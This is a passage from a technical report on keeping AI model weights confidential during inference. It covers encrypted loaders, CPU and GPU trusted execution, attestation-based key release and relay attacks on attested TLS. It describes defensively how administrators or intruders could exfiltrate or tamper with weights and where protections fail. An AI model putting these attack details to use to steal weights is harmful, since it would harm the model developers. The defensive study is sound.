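NVIDIA gives little help with that check. Its rules refer readers to *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* for the controls, but that appendix covers updates, key changes and emergency stops, and has no entry for temporary files. The tested configuration with tmpfs lists four successful results: the CVM starts, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key, and the server answers requests. A guest that left a decrypted model on an open disk could produce all four results.

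### What current loaders do

The inference software largely determines whether a developer has to stage the model. vLLM normally loads a model from a directory on disk or from Hugging Face. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *How to serve a transformed Pytorch model*, vLLM can't load a model that another program has already built in memory. A developer who decrypts the weights with a separate tool therefore has to save them as ordinary files first, in tmpfs or on a disk.

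CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues' encrypted format, avoids the extra files by decrypting inside the library that vLLM uses to read weights. The library still reads the encrypted tensor into one memory buffer, decrypts it into another and copies the result again for Python. Zhu and colleagues found that a tensor of about 300 MiB briefly took up nearly 900 MiB. When they read a whole 32-billion-parameter model through the PyTorch interface, peak memory rose from about 65 GB to 195 GB. At the same ratio, the example model would need 210 GB, and up to two-thirds of that could be plaintext.

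The prototype also keeps each decrypted tensor in memory to avoid decrypting it again. It decrypts a tensor only when a program requests it. The library's documentation on docs.rs presents this as an advantage when several machines each load part of a model, but a server that runs the whole model still decrypts all of it.

vLLM's other option is Tensorizer, a loader from the cloud company CoreWeave that reads a model in pieces. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes loading from a disk or over the network directly to the GPU, with support for encrypted tensors. The plaintext does still pass through ordinary memory, because, as CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* explains, the processor's cores do the decryption. Tensorizer needs a buffer only as large as the biggest tensor, and it can fetch the model from network storage without first saving it to a local disk. vLLM uses what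 Tensorizer calls "plaid mode", in which, according to CoreWeave, only one tensor at a time is in memory on its way to the GPU.

Of the loaders with documented support for encrypted weights, Tensorizer comes closest to streaming without staging. It authenticates each chunk separately but doesn't detect chunks in the wrong order or missing from the end, and it neither encrypts nor authenticates the names and shapes of the tensors. A host administrator could exploit these gaps to break or distort the model, though not to read the weights. To use Tensorizer for sealed bundles, a developer would have to add position checks and a signed manifest. In the setup described in nm-vllm's *Tensorize vLLM Model*, the documentation of an older variant of vLLM, the user supplies the key in a file, which root on an ordinary host can read.

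Triton Inference Server leaves decryption to add-ons. A "repository agent", a plug-in that runs when a model loads or unloads, can decrypt or convert the model. Triton reads models from directories, so an agent that decrypts normally has to put the plaintext files in a temporary directory and point Triton there. The developer has to make sure that this staging directory is in the guest's tmpfs. Some products add their own decryption, such as Eurotech's *Nvidia™ Triton Server inference engine*, which documents a setting for a password that decrypts models in a local directory.

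NIM, NVIDIA's line of ready-made inference containers, keeps downloaded models in a cache directory. Operators commonly map that directory to a folder on the host so that a new container doesn't have to download the models again. For a sealed model, this is suitable only if the cache holds encrypted files. Decrypted or converted weights would have to go somewhere private to the guest.

Confidential Containers, by design, stages a complete plaintext copy of the model inside the guest. Arm's *Confidential Containers* explains that when a developer ships the model in an encrypted container image, the guest has to attest before it can unpack the image. NVIDIA says the download goes directly into encrypted TEE memory. The inference server then reads the unpacked plaintext files.

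A 70 GB model may not fit comfortably in the guest's memory, so the project designed temporary disk storage that the guest itself encrypts and formats. According to slides from a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, one Linux component encrypts the disk and another detects changes to it. At the time of the talk, the project had not settled on a design for storage that survives a restart. NVIDIA now assigns this storage to a component inside the guest that receives keys from the key broker.

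Confidential AI's design falls between staging and streaming. The developer ships an encrypted disk volume, and the CVM presents it to the inference server as an ordinary folder. Linux can decrypt each part as the server reads it, so the disk never has to hold plaintext. The guest's page cache can still accumulate much of the decrypted model, although Linux can drop those pages when it needs the space. Confidential AI promises that the plaintext never leaves memory, which is true only if the guest also keeps swap and its own crash dumps off unencrypted disks.

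### Disk, tmpfs or streaming

The loading method also determines how much memory the server needs. A complete staged copy of the example model takes 70 GB and the loaded copy on the GPU takes another 70 GB, so there is 140 GB of plaintext at the peak. If the inference server also builds a full copy in its own memory before sending it to the GPU, the peak is 210 GB. Streaming needs the 70 GB on the GPU and a small buffer. The buffer could be tiny with the example bundle's 16 MiB chunks, but a loader that works on whole tensors needs a larger one, because a single tensor with 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns takes about 1 GB at 8 bits per weight.

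| Method | Thief with a copy of the disk | Host administrator | Peak plaintext for a 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging on disk, ordinary host | Gets the model from the file or a backup, and perhaps parts of it after deletion | Reads the file | 140 GB, half of it on disk, plus up to 70 GB in the page cache |
| Staging in tmpfs, ordinary host | Fails if nothing goes to swap or a dump | Reads the file | 140 GB, half of it in the host's memory |
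| Staging in tmpfs, inside a CVM | Fails if the guest writes no plaintext to disk | Fails while the TEE holds and the guest sends nothing out | 140 GB, half of it in the CVM's memory |
| Streaming by chunk, inside a CVM | Fails if the guest writes no plaintext to disk | Fails while the TEE holds and the guest sends nothing out | About 70 GB, nearly all of it on the GPU |

Inside a CVM, staging in tmpfs and streaming protect equally well against the host administrator if nothing else goes wrong. Streaming leaves less for hostile code to find if it gets into the guest, and it saves the operator from giving the CVM 70 GB of memory that it needs only during loading. However, every restart requires fetching and decrypting the bundle again, and the software has to support streaming. A streaming loader also sends the first chunks to the GPU before it has checked the last ones, so the server must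 not answer any requests until all 4,173 chunks have passed the check.

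## Decryption inside a confidential virtual machine and its GPU

A loader in a CVM still decrypts the bundle 16 MiB at a time. The processor has to hide each decrypted chunk from the hypervisor while it is in the CVM's memory, and the chunk then has to reach the GPU over a connection that the host can watch. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied that connection on an H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, in a server with AMD SEV-SNP.

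### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

An AES engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts each confidential virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a temporary key unique to that virtual machine.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering with the guest's memory. The hypervisor normally decides which physical page (usually a 4 KB block) each guest address refers to, so it could swap two encrypted pages or put back an old one, and the guest would continue with the wrong data. AMD's earlier SEV had this weakness. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) accepts SEV as the minimum for AMD servers but recommends SEV-SNP to prevent such attacks.

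SEV-SNP adds a page-ownership table, which AMD calls the reverse map table, to record which guest owns each page and which guest address the page belongs to. The hypervisor can assign a page, but the guest has to accept it before using it, and any later change cancels the acceptance. The processor checks the table whenever the host writes to memory or a guest uses a page. It blocks forbidden writes, and if the hypervisor has moved a guest's pages, the guest gets an error instead of the wrong data. A separate security processor, running AMD's firmware, manages the keys, measures the guest at launch and signs the attestation report.

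Intel TDX relies more on software than SEV-SNP does. The TDX module, which Intel signs, runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a CVM, give it a page or run it. The module keeps the page ownership records and maintains the page tables for the CVM's private memory, whereas under SEV-SNP the hypervisor maintains those tables and the processor checks the result.

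| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Host software reads private memory | Gets encrypted data, which newer processors can also hide | Gets a fixed value, not the encrypted data |
| Host software overwrites private memory | The processor blocks the write | The guest's next read fails |
| Host software moves a page | The guest gets an error | Only the module can change the mapping |
| Someone alters the memory chips' contents directly | No cryptographic check | A short check value for each 64 bytes, if the server uses that mode |
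| Someone puts back old contents directly | Not detected | Not detected |
| Host watches timing and page use | Partly exposed | Partly exposed |
| Host stops the CVM | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Under SEV-SNP, the host can read a virtual machine's memory in encrypted form. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so the host can tell when a value repeats. This reveals little about a block of weights that never changes, but it could reveal something about a key while a program is using it.

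Both designs also depend on their firmware being correct. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, including some in the page-ownership table. Anyone who breaks into the CVM can control the GPU too, because the CVM has full authority to configure it.

### Opening a secure channel to the GPU

GPU confidential-computing mode takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU then starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The driver and GPU then use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange to establish a shared secret, even though the host can read every message between them.

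A key exchange doesn't show who is at the other end, so a malicious host could pretend to be a GPU. The CVM therefore also checks a chain of certificates from the key fused into the chip to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one supplied by the driver, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

On the H100, the driver derives 44 session keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the processor that manages the GPU, and six protect traffic with the GPU's security processor. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for application software and one per direction for the operating system.

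According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the GPU can't run any work until either the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag. Someone who controls the guest virtual machine can therefore set the flag without a successful attestation, so a developer can't treat the flag as proof that the GPU passed.

NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but exposes the GPU's performance counters. In that mode the ready flag is already set, but attestation fails. It should fail for a sealed bundle, because the counters could reveal what the GPU is doing.

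### From the CVM to GPU memory

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly, so each chunk takes a detour:

1. The loader decrypts the chunk with the developer's data key, in the CVM's private memory, and checks its tag.
2. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the plaintext again with AES-256-GCM, using a session key.
3. The driver puts the encrypted data in a bounce buffer, which is memory that the CVM has deliberately shared with the host and the GPU.
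4. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the data, checks the new tag and decrypts the weights into a protected region of GPU memory.

The data key never reaches the GPU, and the session key is lost when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets. The ordinary pinned buffers described earlier don't work in this mode, because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, doesn't let programs pin the CVM's memory for the GPU.

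The host can delete or alter data in the bounce buffer, but the GCM tag exposes any change. Replaying an old message doesn't work either, because each side keeps its own count of messages and uses that count as the IV. The GPU checks a repeated message using the next IV, so the tag check fails.

The best independent evidence for this path comes from Gu and colleagues, who identified six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU and could inspect five of them in some detail. They could inspect less of the sixth, CUDA, which carries the model weights, because its main components are closed-source. They saw CUDA software fetch the copy engines' session keys but had to infer the rest.

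Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer Blackwell generation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CVM, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, covering 8.44 GiB in total. This is good evidence that bulk data leaves the GPU encrypted. Weights move from the CVM to the GPU, presumably with the same protection.

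### What the host can still see

On an ordinary server, the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address ranges on the PCIe connection, the link between processor and GPU. Confidential-computing mode puts a firewall in front of these ranges. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read every four-byte location in the H100's 16 MB register range, about 4.2 million locations. The share that returned values fell from 7.94 per cent with the mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA hasn't documented all of these locations, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

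The firewall also blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory. Once a computing unit on the GPU has used the protected region, it can't access memory outside that region, so a GPU program can't write decrypted weights directly into the bounce buffer. The weights have to leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them for the CVM.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two other closed routes: a hardware debugging port and the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to operate the machine remotely. The controller can read only the general health of the GPU.

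Gu and colleagues found that some information still escapes. The GPU and driver encrypted the contents of their commands but not the headers, so a host could see when commands ran. The host could also alter the pointers that show which command comes next, and so might repeat, skip or reorder commands. For one type of transfer, the time taken revealed something about its size. They reported these findings to NVIDIA.

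None of the leaks exposed weights. The most worrying one for a sealed bundle involves memory wiping. The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, so the host can't change them, but the completion signal is unprotected. A host might therefore make the driver treat the wipe as finished when it wasn't. Gu and colleagues didn't show that data could be recovered this way, and the GPU's security processor should also wipe the protected region before a reset makes it visible again.

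### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

On Hopper, the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory, and access control prevents the host from accessing that memory. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of chips inside the same package as the processor. Reading the weights directly from these chips would require opening the package and probing its tiny connections, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such an attack.

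Data-centre Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 also have HBM in the package. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they tested only performance and took the security properties as given. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose white paper covers both Hopper and Blackwell, describe the GPU as decrypting data into protected memory and do not claim that it encrypts HBM. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a developer should assume that a B200, like an H100, holds the weights in HBM as plaintext protected by access controls.

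The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is different because its memory chips sit on the circuit board, outside the GPU package, so someone with physical access to the card could in principle tap the wiring between them. NVIDIA says the card encrypts traffic to this memory, so a passive tap should record only ciphertext. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the GPU detects altered traffic or old data that an attacker has put back. Without such detection, the card would protect less well against tampering than against eavesdropping.

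In the table below, attacker 3 controls the hypervisor and firmware, and attacker 4 can also open the machine.

| Place | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CVM memory | Encrypted data at most, while the TEE holds | Encrypted data, but can put back old contents |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe connection | Encrypted data, with its size and timing | The same |
| HBM in the GPU package (H100, B200) | Blocked | Plaintext, if the attacker can open and probe the package |
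| External memory (RTX PRO 6000) | Blocked | Encrypted data; protection against changes is unclear |

### Models that need several GPUs

The example model barely fits in the 80 GB of memory on one H100 and leaves little space for users' requests. Many larger models have to be split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

For Hopper, NVIDIA provides a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one CVM takes all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The CVM's traffic with each GPU still goes through bounce buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted for speed. The host's software has no ordinary access to this traffic, but someone who tapped the links or compromised a switch could read it. Most of it is intermediate results, although software can also copy weights between GPUs during loading.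 An attacker who could choose prompts and record enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might also be able to reconstruct some of its weights.

In August 2025, Protected PCIe couldn't change its session keys while running, so NVIDIA advised users to restart the CVM when they needed new ones. NVIDIA warns that a privileged attacker could collect encrypted traffic between restarts and try to break the key.

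Blackwell is meant to close the NVLink gap by encrypting traffic between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which one CVM can use up to eight GPUs with encrypted links, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, Blackwell still supported only one GPU per CVM. By 2026, NVIDIA listed encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs as a feature of its HGX B200 and B300 systems, and Asad and Grunseid had run models on eight B200s this way. In their test, turning on confidential computing reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent. This is consistent with encryption, but they did not try to read the traffic.

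Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, so a single server can hold very large models. Using more than one server is harder because confidential-computing mode blocks the usual direct transfers from a GPU to a network card. The data has to travel through the CVM and its bounce buffers instead.

A newer arrangement, based on a standard called TDISP, would remove the bounce buffer. The CVM would check the GPU and then let it read private memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's drivers were still using bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid didn't have a working version on their servers in June. With TDISP, a compromised GPU could read the CVM memory open to it, instead of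 only what the driver sends.

### The code inside the boundary

This hardware protects the weights from software outside the CVM, but the software inside needs access to them in plaintext. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the program that obtains the data key, decrypts the weights, loads them and runs the model must be inside the protected boundary, and so must the GPU if it processes plaintext. The storage for the encrypted weights, the program that starts the TEE and the proxies that carry its network traffic can stay outside.

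Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend putting as little as possible inside the confidential virtual machine. The program shouldn't contain secrets before it starts, because its files are normally readable and someone could reverse-engineer them. It should be a general-purpose loader that receives the key after attestation. The same image can then run several models, and the developer has fewer versions to inspect.

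Hostile code that gets in through a malformed request has the inference server's access, so it can use the driver to fetch the weights from the GPU. The copy engine would encrypt them, and the driver would decrypt them for the attacker. At one gigabit per second, all 70 GB could leave in under ten minutes. An administrator working with the attacker could let the traffic through, so any limit on outgoing data has to be enforced inside the CVM.

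Besides the request parser, an attacker can target the small programs inside the TEE that look up network addresses, set up encrypted connections and contact the key service. The host administrator controls the network and can answer any of these programs with malicious data. The TEE also contains the guest's Linux kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch, and a bug in any of them may be enough to expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing unused software and network ports, and checking whatever remains.

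The build process also needs protection, because an attacker who alters the program before its measurement goes on the approved list can make a malicious version look legitimate. One remedy is a reproducible build, which lets several parties build the program from source and compare results, as outsiders can with Cohere's code. The customer has reason to take part because the program handles the customer's data as well as the weights.

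Someone with authority inside the CVM can do the same damage as a bug. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against Kubernetes administrators who can run commands inside the CVM. The system gives keys to the attested application, not to the whole CVM, and turns off memory dumps in the guest. In the paper's tests, it was not meaningfully slower than an ordinary CVM. The defence still depends on trusting the guest's kernel, which measures and attests the application.

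### What the protection costs

Encryption itself is most noticeable when the weights are loaded onto the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of 51.6 GB/s from the processor to a B200 GPU without confidential computing. With it on, they report about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, and don't explain the difference. At these speeds, the example model would take 7 or 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. More processor cores don't help, because only about one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. This delay normally occurs only when the server starts, as the weights then stay on the GPU.

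Once the model is running, most of the delay on a single GPU comes from sending instructions to it. Each submission of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The rough formula is:

extra time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

In a test of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on one B200, vLLM made about 185 submissions to the GPU in each step, which produced one new token for each of eight requests. Under confidential computing, these submissions added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51, and cut throughput by a third. Bundling the submissions removes most of this delay. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, a step took 2.41 times as long under confidential computing as without it when the operations were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were sent as one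 bundle.

Software can also make the GPU wait for each token to be copied back to the processor. Without confidential computing, the inference program SGLang avoids this delay by copying each token while the GPU calculates the next step. With confidential computing on, the unmodified program lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput in Asad and Grunseid's test of an 8-billion-parameter model. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread nearly eliminated the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model, the tested model closest in size to the example.

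| Measured by | Hardware and model | Workload | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, up to 32 requests | Within noise |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1,024 in, 2,048 out, 32 requests | 2.8–3.6% |
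| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, same model | Same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 1,024 in, 256 out, 32 requests | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 1,024 in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, same model | 8,192 in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0–3.6% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 128 in, 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8% falling to 35.0% |

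All of these servers used Intel TDX. The H200 is a Hopper GPU, and its figures depend on that test's small model, short answers and software as well as the hardware, so they don't show that Blackwell is ten times better. Asad and Grunseid's unpatched result on a B200 is about as bad as the best H200 figure, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from software.

Encrypting the NVLink traffic between several GPUs causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. The slowdown is greatest when prompts are long compared with the answers, because reading a prompt requires large exchanges between the GPUs. Training requires such exchanges throughout, and its performance fell by 10 to 13 per cent in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests.

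Their main result is a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference. Both researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and single runs in their multi-GPU tests varied by about two percentage points. NVIDIA has the same interest and describes protected performance as up to 98 per cent of normal, although its own table includes a figure as low as 92.5 per cent. Together, the results support an estimated loss of a few per cent for long answers on current hardware with patched software. A developer who installs standard software without checking it could lose a third of the server's capacity.

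### Machines without a protected processor and GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a CVM. An older server, a workstation or a laptop may have a small TEE in its processor but an ordinary GPU that root controls. Researchers have tried to run models on such machines without giving the GPU the real weights.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, disguise the weights mathematically. The processor's TEE proves its identity, receives the key and decrypts the model. It then multiplies each matrix of weights W by two secret random matrices, P and Q, and gives the GPU only the result, PWQ. When a user sends an input, the TEE disguises it in a way that cancels P. The GPU calculates with the disguised weights, and the TEE removes the remaining disguise from the answer. In simplified form, for an input x:

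(xP⁻¹)(PWQ) = xWQ

Multiplying by the inverse of Q then gives xW, the same result as using the original weights. Models also contain operations other than matrix multiplication, so Amulet rearranges these into a form that it can disguise too. Data crosses between the TEE and the rest of the machine only twice for each inference, however many layers the model has.

Mao and colleagues assume that the user controls the operating system, the GPU and all memory outside the TEE, and can send unlimited requests. They offer a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights, but they exclude attacks that copy a model's behaviour by studying its answers. Such proofs deserve close outside scrutiny, because other researchers found that an earlier scheme, ShadowNet, leaked information through patterns in its disguised weights.

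Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was still eight to nine times faster than running everything in the processor's TEE. The largest type of model tested was GPT-2, whose biggest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, is less than one-fortieth of the example's size. A language model also performs a new inference for every token, so Amulet would have to repeat its two crossings each time. It may suit small models on personal devices, but it is unproven for the kind of model that developers ship in sealed bundles.

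CloakLM instead scrambles the layout of the model in GPU memory. The GPU still has to find the right weights, so the protection depends on keeping the true layout secret. This is weaker than keeping root out of the memory, because root controls an ordinary GPU and can watch what it does. Scrambling could still slow down a thief who obtains only a single copy of the memory.

GuardAIn instead puts the protection in an AI accelerator that doesn't rely on the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the general principle that only the accelerator can obtain the data key, while the rest of the server just passes along encrypted files. The weights would then never be in plaintext in the processor's memory, and flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX wouldn't expose them. The accelerator would have to take over the CVM's work, including attestation and decrypting the bundle, so a developer can't get this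 protection by installing new software on an ordinary GPU.

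## Attestation and the release of the key

A loader inside a confidential virtual machine starts without the data key and must request it from a key broker over a network that the host administrator controls. The broker's only information about the server comes from the messages it receives, and the administrator could have copied, delayed or replaced any of them.

### From challenge to key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the exchange for a CVM with a confidential GPU. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, describe a similar exchange that uses only the processor's report. Their document is a public draft from NIST, numbered IR 8320E. It adds a step that NVIDIA doesn't mention: the CVM generates a key pair, and the broker encrypts its reply to the public half. Combined, the two procedures work like this:

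1. The host administrator starts the CVM from the developer's image, and the processor measures the image.
2. The loader generates a key pair. The private key stays in the CVM's memory, but anyone may see the public key, *pk*.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, *N*, which is a random 32-byte number that it uses only once.
4. The guest passes *N* to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report, *G*, which contains *N* and describes the GPU's firmware and settings.
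5. The guest asks the processor for a signed report, *C*, and ties it to *N*, *pk* and *G*.
6. The guest sends *C*, *G* and *pk* to the verifier, which checks both signatures and compares the contents with its reference values.
7. The broker applies the developer's release policy to the result.
8. If the result satisfies the policy, the broker encrypts the data key to *pk* and sends it to the CVM.
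9. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and starts decrypting the bundle's 4,173 chunks.

Step 5 relies on a 64-byte field in the processor's report that the guest can fill with anything. The processor signs the field without interpreting it. One way to fill it is:

user field = N ‖ SHA-256(pk ‖ G)

The ‖ sign joins two values end to end. The challenge and the hash are 32 bytes each, so they fill the field exactly. The verifier already has *N* and has received *pk* and *G*, so it can calculate the 64 bytes itself and compare them with the field.

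Bartock and colleagues built their prototype in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine (CVM) on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intel's verification service checks the CVM's attestation report and returns a signed token containing the CVM's public key. The CVM forwards the token to the broker, which checks it against a release policy and then requests the data key from a separate key management system. That system applies its own policy, so either it or the broker can block the release.

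The draft's outline of these steps doesn't include a random challenge, so the broker might accept an old token that hasn't expired. The broker would then encrypt the data key to an old public key, which helps an attacker only if he has the matching private key.

### The release rule

The developer's policy should release the key only if eight conditions hold at once:

release = chains ∧ challenge ∧ measurement ∧ firmware ∧ debug off ∧ GPU mode ∧ same launch ∧ receiving key

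The ∧ sign means "and", so a single false term is enough for a refusal. The broker must also fail closed, which means that it treats a missing report or an unfinished check as false. The terms mean the following:

- Chains: the signatures on both reports lead through valid, unrevoked certificates to the manufacturers' root certificates.
- Challenge: both reports contain the *N* that the verifier has just sent.
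- Measurement: the CVM's measurement is on the developer's approved list.
- Firmware: the processor and the GPU both run at least the minimum versions.
- Debug off: neither device allows debugging, which could let the host read protected memory.
- GPU mode: the GPU is in full confidential-computing mode, not its development mode.
- Same launch: the hash in *C* matches *G*, so the two reports come from one start of one CVM.
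- Receiving key: the same hash matches *pk*, the key to which the broker will encrypt.

NVIDIA's grounds for refusal correspond to the first six terms: revoked certificates, stale evidence, unexpected measurements, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and an unapproved GPU state. NVIDIA doesn't list the last two terms. It does tie the processor and GPU reports to the same challenge, but an administrator with two servers could pass that challenge to both and combine the first server's processor report with the second server's GPU report.

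Suppose the policy approves measurement 9c4e and firmware version 24 or later, and the verifier has just sent the challenge 71d0. (Real measurements and challenges are much longer.) The table shows an honest request and three dishonest ones.

| Term | Honest request | Modified image | GPU protection off | Replayed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Challenge | 71d0 | 71d0 | 71d0 | 2b96, fails |
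| Measurement | 9c4e | e815, fails | 9c4e | 9c4e |
| Firmware | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Debug off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPU mode | On | On | Off, fails | On |
| Same launch | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Receiving key | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Decision | Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second request, the administrator has changed the image so that it copies the decrypted weights to the host's disk. The new image can answer the challenge and specify a key that the administrator knows, but it can't set its own measurement, because the processor calculates that. It could also keep the approved program's name, but as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out, keeping the name doesn't restore the measurements of the original image and its start-up settings.

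In the third request, the image is genuine but the administrator has switched off the GPU's confidential mode. The table covers the case where the GPU still returns a signed report. If it returns none, the broker fails closed and refuses to release the key. The administrator might try to substitute a report from a protected GPU in another server, but the guest has already hashed its own GPU's report into *C*, so the "same launch" term would be false.

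The fourth request consists of reports that the administrator recorded during an honest start the day before. They match each other and their signatures are still valid, but they were produced for yesterday's challenge, so the broker rejects them. Even without that check, the broker would encrypt the data key to yesterday's public key, and the private key should have disappeared with yesterday's CVM. The challenge protects the developer if someone has obtained that private key.

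A dishonest administrator could also forward a fresh, genuine report and attach his own public key in place of *pk*. The hash would no longer match, so the broker would refuse to release the decryption key.

The last two terms can be trusted only if the measurement term holds, because the guest fills in the field they rely on. Approved code fills it in correctly, but a modified image can make both terms true for any key and any GPU report. If the developer approves a bad image by mistake, the last two terms give no protection.

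### What a valid report does not prove

A server can meet all eight terms and still leak its weights. A measurement identifies the code but can't show that the code is free of flaws. The eight systems with flawed disk encryption, for example, would still have passed attestation.

A valid report also doesn't show where the machine is, because a processor signs the same kind of report whether it is in a guarded data centre or a thief's home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues that attestation is insufficient because it matters where a TEE runs. A developer could add a ninth term that accepts only listed chips, but would need a reliable source for the list and a way to detect if anyone moved a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to. This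 is useful if the developer trusts that organisation to guard the machine, but it helps much less with a sealed bundle, because the server's owner may be the one trying to copy the weights.

The verifier also cannot tell from a valid signature whether it was made by the processor or by a thief with a stolen key, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out. An attacker with a processor's signing key could write a report that meets every condition the verifier sets for the processor, name his own public key in it, and attach a genuine GPU report.

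### Relay attacks on attested TLS

NVIDIA's flow delivers the key to the CVM "over a secure channel" but doesn't specify how to build one. A common choice is attested TLS, a variant of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In ordinary TLS, the client and server begin with a handshake, in which they calculate a shared secret and the server proves its identity with a certificate. They derive one key for the rest of the handshake and another for the data that follows. In attested TLS, the server also provides an attestation report. To release a weight key this way, the broker would connect as the client, and the CVM would be the server.

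Some versions send the report instead of a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two of these and found that an attacker could divert the client to a different server. The client would know that it had reached an approved TEE, but not whose it was. In 2025, Sardar had already described how an attacker could divert a client within the same data centre or to another one.

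In a relay attack, the report comes from a genuine TEE, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted by the security conference ESORICS, tested seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none was sufficient.

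The table lists what each method puts in the report's user field. A nonce is a random number used once, such as the verifier's challenge. The early exporter is a value that both sides calculate from the first part of the handshake. The last column shows the strongest secret to which each method ties the report. It is based on results in an earlier version of a draft by Sardar and colleagues.

| Method | Value in the report | Ties the report to |
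|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | None of the connection's secrets |
| 2 | Client's attestation nonce | None of the connection's secrets |
| 3 | Early exporter | The shared secret |
| 4 | Server's public key | None of the connection's secrets |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | The shared secret |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | None of the connection's secrets |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | The shared secret |

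A weight key would be encrypted with the connection's data key, but no method ties the attestation report to that data key. Doing so is difficult because the server sends its report before the data key exists, as Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Sardar and colleagues designed a stronger method, but it ties the report only to the key for the rest of the handshake.

Method 1 is the easiest to attack. The client sends its random number to the attacker, who passes it to a genuine TEE, receives a signed report containing that number, and forwards the report to the client. The client accepts the report because everything in it is true, although it contains no information about the connection between the client and the attacker.

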